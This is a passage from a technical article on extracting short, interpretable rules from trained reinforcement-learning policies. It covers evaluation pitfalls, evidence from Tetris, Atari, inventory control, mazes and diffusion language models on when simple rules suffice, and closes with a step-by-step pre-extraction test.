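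Someone who only needs a car that stays on the road can still choose the program. But before crediting that result to the program's simple form, evaluators should first train the network with the same inputs and an equally cautious reward.

The value-retained formula can also give misleading results when conditions change. Suppose the baseline earns 60, while the teacher drops to 50 and the rule to 52. The formula gives (52 − 60) / (50 − 60) = 80%, although the baseline is now better than both. Evaluators should therefore always report the three returns with the percentage.

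### The cost of measuring the state

Unlike a fixed schedule, a rule that responds to the state requires someone to measure that state. *To Measure or Not* (2025) includes this cost in a crop-management problem by making each measurement an action and subtracting its price from the reward. The same method works for a distilled rule, and the evaluation should subtract the cost of measuring every input the rule uses.

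In the three-stage review model, the priority rule gains 2.529 workflows over the best calendar. Over 30 discounted periods, this is 0.127 workflows per period, or about one and a half times the cost of a review. If tracking the skills of three specialists and three AIs costs more than 0.127 workflows per period, the calendar is better, even though the rule retains 99.998% of the adaptive gain.

Measuring can also change the state. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) considers programs that ask users about their emotions to choose suitable support, where the questions may do harm later. Heydari points out that testing specialists without AI takes up their time but also gives them practice. An evaluation that reads the state directly from the simulator misses both effects, so the simulated test has to include the measuring.

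### Choosing the rule before the final test

Extraction usually produces many candidates, such as trees of different sizes or formulas with different constants. Picking the one with the highest test score makes the result look better than it is. If 20 candidates are equally good and each average return has a standard error of 10 units, the highest score will be about 19 units too high on average. If the teacher gains 100 units over the baseline, this error adds 19 percentage points to the estimate of the value retained.

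Selecting among training runs has the same effect. When Patterson and colleagues repeated the half-cheetah experiment, they came closest to the published SAC results by keeping only the best five of 30 runs. They call this bad practice, and also warn against trying different performance measures until one favours the new method.

The remedy is to choose the rule, its constants, the outcome and the baseline using one set of episodes, then run the final comparison once on another set. For claims about a new setting, Heydari adds that the choice of rule and any retuning must use only results from the original setting. If someone adjusts the rule after seeing how it performs in the new setting, the adjusted rule needs a fresh test because those results influenced its design.

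## When a simple rule recovers most of the value

Suppose a teacher policy gains 10 units of return over the baseline, and two rules distilled from it each run for 100 steps. Rule A differs from the teacher on 20 steps, each with an action gap of 0.01, so it loses 0.2 units and retains 98% of the gain with 80% fidelity. Rule B differs on only one step, but the action gap there is 5, so it retains 50% of the gain with 99% fidelity.

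The action-gap identity makes this arithmetic exact for any rule, but it doesn't show in advance whether a short rule with small gaps exists. Such a rule probably exists if most decisions are easy or unimportant, if the good policy has a simple shape, or if people already have a good heuristic. Mathematicians have proved that some idealised problems have optimal policies with a simple shape. The evidence for the other two conditions comes from measurements on particular games and systems.

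### Most decisions are easy or hardly matter

Some decisions hardly matter. Others matter but are easy, because one action is so clearly better that even a crude rule picks it.

Şimşek, Algorta and Kothiyal (2016), in *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris*, studied easy decisions. In Tetris, the player places falling pieces on a grid, and full rows disappear. Programs usually score each possible placement with a weighted sum of features, such as the number of holes it leaves and the height at which the piece lands. Şimşek and colleagues found that a player can usually choose well without knowing good weights, for three reasons:

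- *Simple dominance.* A placement with one hole at height 4 is better than one with two holes at height 5, whatever the weights, because it is better on both features.
- *Cumulative dominance.* A placement with no holes at height 5 is at least as good as one with one hole at height 4, as long as a hole counts at least as much as a unit of height. The player needs to know only the order of the weights.
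- *Noncompensation.* An advantage on a more important feature often outweighs all the disadvantages on less important ones.

A Tetris piece has a median of 17 possible placements. According to *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2019), simple dominance reduces the median to 3 and cumulative dominance to 1. The order of the weights is therefore enough to determine the choice in at least half of all decisions. The earlier study also found simple dominance in backgammon.

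Easy decisions don't guarantee a high return, though. In Tetris, a six-feature formula that an amateur player tuned by hand cleared an average of 660,000 lines per game. The best learned player that Algorta and Şimşek list cleared 51 million. The hand-tuned formula played a version in which games ended sooner, which exaggerates the difference, but a large one probably remains. A Tetris game continues until mistakes fill the grid, so a player who makes serious mistakes half as often may last about twice as long. The best learned player is itself a weighted sum of nine features, so a short rule with well-chosen features and weights can achieve all of the learned value in Tetris.

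In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) measured how many of a network's decisions matter. They ran each trained policy many times and, in randomly chosen states, replaced its action with a default, repeating the previous action. They then ranked the states with formulas that software engineers use to locate bugs. A state ranks high if runs tend to succeed when the policy acts there and fail when the default replaces it. They then let the policy act only in the top-ranked states and counted how many of these it needed to recover 90% of its original return.

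| Task | Share of states the policy needs | Share of steps in which it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 31% | 22% |
| Pong | 21% | 42% |
| Breakout | 10% | 54% |
| Finding the gap in a wall | 49% | 76% |
| Seaquest | 48% | 92% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 93% |

The share of steps is the more informative column, because a few states can account for most of an episode. In Space Invaders, the policy has to act in only 30% of states, but those states make up 93% of steps. The results for the pole and Pong support the idea that most decisions hardly matter, but the results for most of the other games don't. In 13 of the 23 Atari games, the policy had to act in at least 84% of steps.

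In six more games, the return never reached 90% of the original, even when the policy acted in every ranked state. Pouget and colleagues attribute this to test runs that missed many states, so these games provide little evidence about how many decisions matter. Repeating the last action is also a crude default, and a better one might replace the policy in more steps.

Even on the favourable tasks, the network makes the remaining decisions. A short rule has to replace the network for those decisions too, and the ranking doesn't show how long that rule would be.

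### The good policy has a simple shape

Inventory management has some of the best-known simple policies. Suppose a shop decides each period how many units to order, orders arrive at once, and customers who find the shelf empty leave. If demand has the same distribution in every period, the best policy is an order-up-to rule:

order = max(S − stock, 0)

The level S should cover demand with probability u / (u + h), where u is the loss from a missed sale and h is the cost of holding a leftover unit. If a missed sale costs 5 and a leftover unit costs 1, the shop should stock enough to meet demand in five periods out of six.

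Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon (2025) trained networks on this problem without building in the order-up-to rule, in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*. The network's inputs were the stock, the product's prices and costs, and the last 32 demands. For each extra unit in stock, the trained network ordered almost exactly one unit fewer, as the rule does. Training on as few as three products was enough to produce this pattern, although the order-up-to levels were poor.

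The researchers then made the problem harder. The table compares average returns per period on 100,000 simulated products.

| Problem | Network | Order-up-to rule, standard level | Order-up-to rule, tuned level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate delivery | 4,549 | 4,568 (optimal) | |
| Delivery after 2 periods | 4,419 | 4,384 | |
| Delivery after 7 periods | 4,313 | 4,081 | |
| Goods expire after 2 periods | 4,177 | 3,392 | 4,208 |
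| Goods expire after 7 periods | 4,539 | 4,553 | 4,563 |

For goods that expire after two periods, the rule with the standard level earns 19% less than the network, but with a tuned level it earns slightly more. The form of the rule was good enough, and only the level was wrong. Maggiar and colleagues tuned the level for each product on the test products themselves, which favours the rule a little.

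The network's lead over the standard order-up-to rule grows from 0.79% to 5.68% as the delivery time rises from two periods to seven. The rule adds up all the stock on hand and on the way, but with slow deliveries it also matters when each unit will arrive. No order-up-to rule is optimal in this case. But the standard level comes from a model in which customers wait for their goods, and the study didn't tune it for slow deliveries, so part of the 5.68% may come from a poorly chosen level.

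In *DeepStock*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) built an ordering rule into their policy for Tmall, Alibaba's online marketplace, from the start. The policy orders the difference between a target stock level and the stock on hand and on the way. The target is a weighted sum of five terms, such as recent sales and forecast sales, and a neural network chooses the weights from 190 features of the product.

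On Alibaba's records, these two constraints greatly helped one training method, DDPG. Without them, the share of days that products were out of stock was 10.1 percentage points higher, and each unit stayed in the warehouse 6.1 days longer. The constraints made much less difference with another method, which computes gradients through the whole simulation. Each combination of method and constraints had only ten tuning attempts, so the constraints may mainly make up for a lack of tuning.

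Alibaba introduced the policy for most of its Tmall products in April 2025. Compared with a simulation of the previous system for that month, imported products spent one day less in the warehouse and domestic products two days less, with no detectable change in stockouts. By October 2025, the policy managed all the products that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, covering over a million combinations of product and warehouse.

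DeepStock still uses a network to set the target, so it isn't a short rule. But it responds to stock by simply subtracting it from the target, and the difficult part is predicting demand. A distilled rule can work the same way, with a learned demand forecast as one of its inputs. Maggiar and colleagues tested this combination on sales data from an Ecuadorian grocery chain. An order-up-to rule with a neural forecast earned 2,281 per period, and a network that chose the orders directly earned 2,301, only 0.85% more.

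### A theorem about mazes

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* that mazes have optimal policies in the form of shallow trees. For a maze with k obstacles in d dimensions, one such tree uses linear tests and has a depth of order log k + 2ᵈ.

In two dimensions, extending the edges of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze divides the free space into rectangles. From any point, some shortest route goes to a corner of the rectangle containing it and then from corner to corner until it reaches the goal. The tree finds the current rectangle by binary search, compares the routes through its four corners and picks the shortest.

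The theorem assumes that the maze is known, each obstacle is a box with sides parallel to the axes, and every step carries the same penalty. It also assumes that moves either always work or fail with a fixed probability, leaving the agent where it was, so it doesn't cover a robot that sometimes slides sideways.

A shallow tree can also be very large. With 100 obstacles in two dimensions, 201 lines in each direction can form about 40,000 rectangles. Binary search finds the right one in 16 tests, so each decision is quick and a person can follow it. Reading the whole policy would mean checking tens of thousands of branches. The theorem therefore rules out a trade-off between return and depth, but not between return and size. Depth can also become a problem in higher dimensions, because 2ᵈ is 1,024 when d is 10.

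### A good heuristic already exists

For some problems, people found a good rule before anyone trained a network. For example, a diffusion language model starts with an answer that is all blanks and fills in several words or word fragments, called tokens, at each step. Filling many blanks at once is faster but leads to more errors. A common heuristic for choosing which blanks to fill next is to fill every one where the model's most likely token has a probability above a fixed threshold.

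Jazbec, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models*, trained small networks to decide which blanks to fill, rewarding answers that were correct and fast. When the model wrote in blocks of 32 tokens from left to right, the learned policies only matched the threshold rule. When it could fill any of 256 positions at any time, they did better than the rule. In that setting, the threshold rule sometimes did worse than filling blanks at random, and giving it more steps no longer helped.

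Writing in blocks probably does some of what the policy would otherwise have to do, because it prevents the model from settling the end of an answer before writing the beginning. Researchers also developed the threshold rule largely for writing in blocks. A heuristic can therefore nearly match a learned policy under the conditions it was designed for and perform poorly under others.

With blocks, the teacher gains almost nothing over the threshold rule, so there is no reason to extract a rule from it. The teacher gains more without blocks, but Jazbec and colleagues didn't extract a rule, so their study doesn't show how much of that gain a short one would keep.

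An existing heuristic is most useful for extracting a simple rule when the learned policy improves on it in a few visible ways. This was true of the genetic-algorithm rule and the heuristic for competing platforms, where researchers only had to modify a rule they already had.

### What works against a short rule

Raw images are a poor starting point because no single pixel means much. When Pouget and colleagues replaced the screen image in Breakout with the coordinates of the ball and paddle, the policy had to act in 41% of steps instead of 54%.

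A policy that uses a long history can still be turned into a simple rule if a few numbers summarise that history. In the inventory problem with immediate delivery, Maggiar and colleagues tested a rule that reduced the last 32 demands to an average and a standard deviation. It earned 4,548.95 per period, exactly as much as the network, though it had the advantage of using the correct family of demand distributions. An average and a standard deviation would not be enough for a product that sells mostly at Christmas.

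Opponents who adapt can exploit a rule because it is predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who follows any fixed pattern will lose every round once the opponent works it out, while random play breaks even on average. Mansour and colleagues write that chess and Go had strong neural players, but nobody had found an interpretable policy for either game.

A rule is also harder to find when several controls interact, because the best setting of one depends on the others, but the rule can still be short. Maggiar and colleagues studied a shop that buys from a fast, expensive supplier and a slow, cheap one. A rule with two order-up-to levels earned 0.35% more than the network when the slow supplier took four periods to deliver, but the network earned 1.68% more when delivery took nine. The rule did well as long as the shop could set both orders well enough from total stock alone.

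If the learned policy is poorly trained, a simple rule may have little value to recover from it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) warns that reinforcement learning can settle on a poor policy without any sign of failure. In the survey's simulations, exact dynamic programming generally did as well as reinforcement learning or better wherever an exact solution could be computed. Tuning also makes a large difference. In one of Xie and colleagues' simulated problems, PPO needed 32 tuning attempts to overtake the simulation-gradient method, but only 7 when the order-up-to form was built in.

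A mediocre policy may still choose well in the states that matter most. Pouget and colleagues compared a good and a bad policy for balancing a pole on a cart and found that they agreed on 80% of actions in the top tenth of states, ranked by importance. They differed mostly in lower-ranked states. A rule copied from the bad policy might therefore get the critical decisions right but lose return in many minor ones.

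### How a rule can beat its teacher

A small rule can remove random errors from the teacher's behaviour. Suppose one action is best throughout a region of the state space, but a half-trained teacher picks it in only 70% of those states, with the errors scattered at random. A tree with a single leaf for this region chooses the most common action, so with a hundred recorded states it will almost certainly choose the right one. If each error has a gap of 1, the teacher loses 30 units over 100 steps in the region and the tree loses nothing. This is a likely reason the power-grid tree beat its teacher.

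A small decision tree can remove a learned policy's errors only if they are scattered. If the policy makes the same mistake in 70% of the region covered by one leaf, the tree will make that mistake throughout that region. A larger tree removes fewer scattered errors because it has enough leaves to copy them individually.

A rule can also do better than its teacher in states that were rare or absent in the teacher's training data. Maggiar and colleagues trained 200 networks on the grocery data, each on a sample of 1,000 products, and tested them on later years that included Christmas peaks and an earthquake. The median return was 2,198 per period, but the average was about −735,000. Some networks responded to unusually high stock by ordering even more, which raised the stock further. An order-up-to rule with a sensible level can't do this, because it orders nothing when stock is above that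 level. The researchers prevented the failures by penalising networks during training if their orders rose with stock, which barely changed the median return.

Sometimes the rule can run on problems too large for the teacher. *Adaptive Policies for Resource Generation in a Quantum Network* (Tacettin, Qu and colleagues, 2025) considers two computers that need several shared quantum links at once. Each attempt to create a link may fail, and finished links decay while the rest are being made. Before each attempt, the policy chooses between a higher chance of success and a longer-lasting link.

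Tacettin and colleagues computed the best policies by dynamic programming, studied their structure and wrote a simple heuristic. The heuristic matched the best policy exactly for hardware similar to that in current experiments, and took less than 3% longer for hardware with better memory. The best policy was up to 20 times as fast as always making the same choice. At that ratio, the heuristic keeps at least 99.8% of the time the best policy saves.

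With more links, there are too many states for dynamic programming, but the heuristic still works. In one such case, it was nearly a million times as fast as always making the same choice. We don't know how far it falls short of the optimal policy, because that policy can't be computed at that size.

### A test before extracting anything

A practitioner with a teacher and a simulator can check most of these conditions in a few steps.

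1. Tune the best simple policy available, then run it and the teacher on the same episodes. If the teacher's lead is too small to matter, use the simple policy and stop.
2. Check the teacher. Solve a small version of the problem exactly if possible, or train a second teacher and see whether the two disagree in critical states.
3. Let the simple policy act wherever the teacher's Q function gives its action a gap below some limit ε, and let the teacher act elsewhere. Raise ε gradually and record the return and the share of steps in which the teacher still acts.
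4. In the states left to the teacher, vary one input at a time and plot the teacher's action. Look for thresholds, straight lines and inputs that make no difference.
5. Replace long histories and minor inputs with averages, and run the teacher again. If the return drops sharply, the rule will need that information in some form.

If the Q values are accurate, the third step guarantees that the combined policy loses at most ε per step relative to the teacher. Suppose the simple policy earns 60 over 100 steps and the teacher earns 100. With ε = 0.05, the loss can't exceed 5. If the simple policy handles 85% of the steps and the return falls only to 97, the combination keeps 37 of the teacher's 40-unit advantage, and the new rule has to replace the teacher in only 15 steps. If the simple policy can handle only 10% of the steps before the return falls to 80, most decisions matter, and a short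 rule will work only if the plots in step 4 show a simple pattern.
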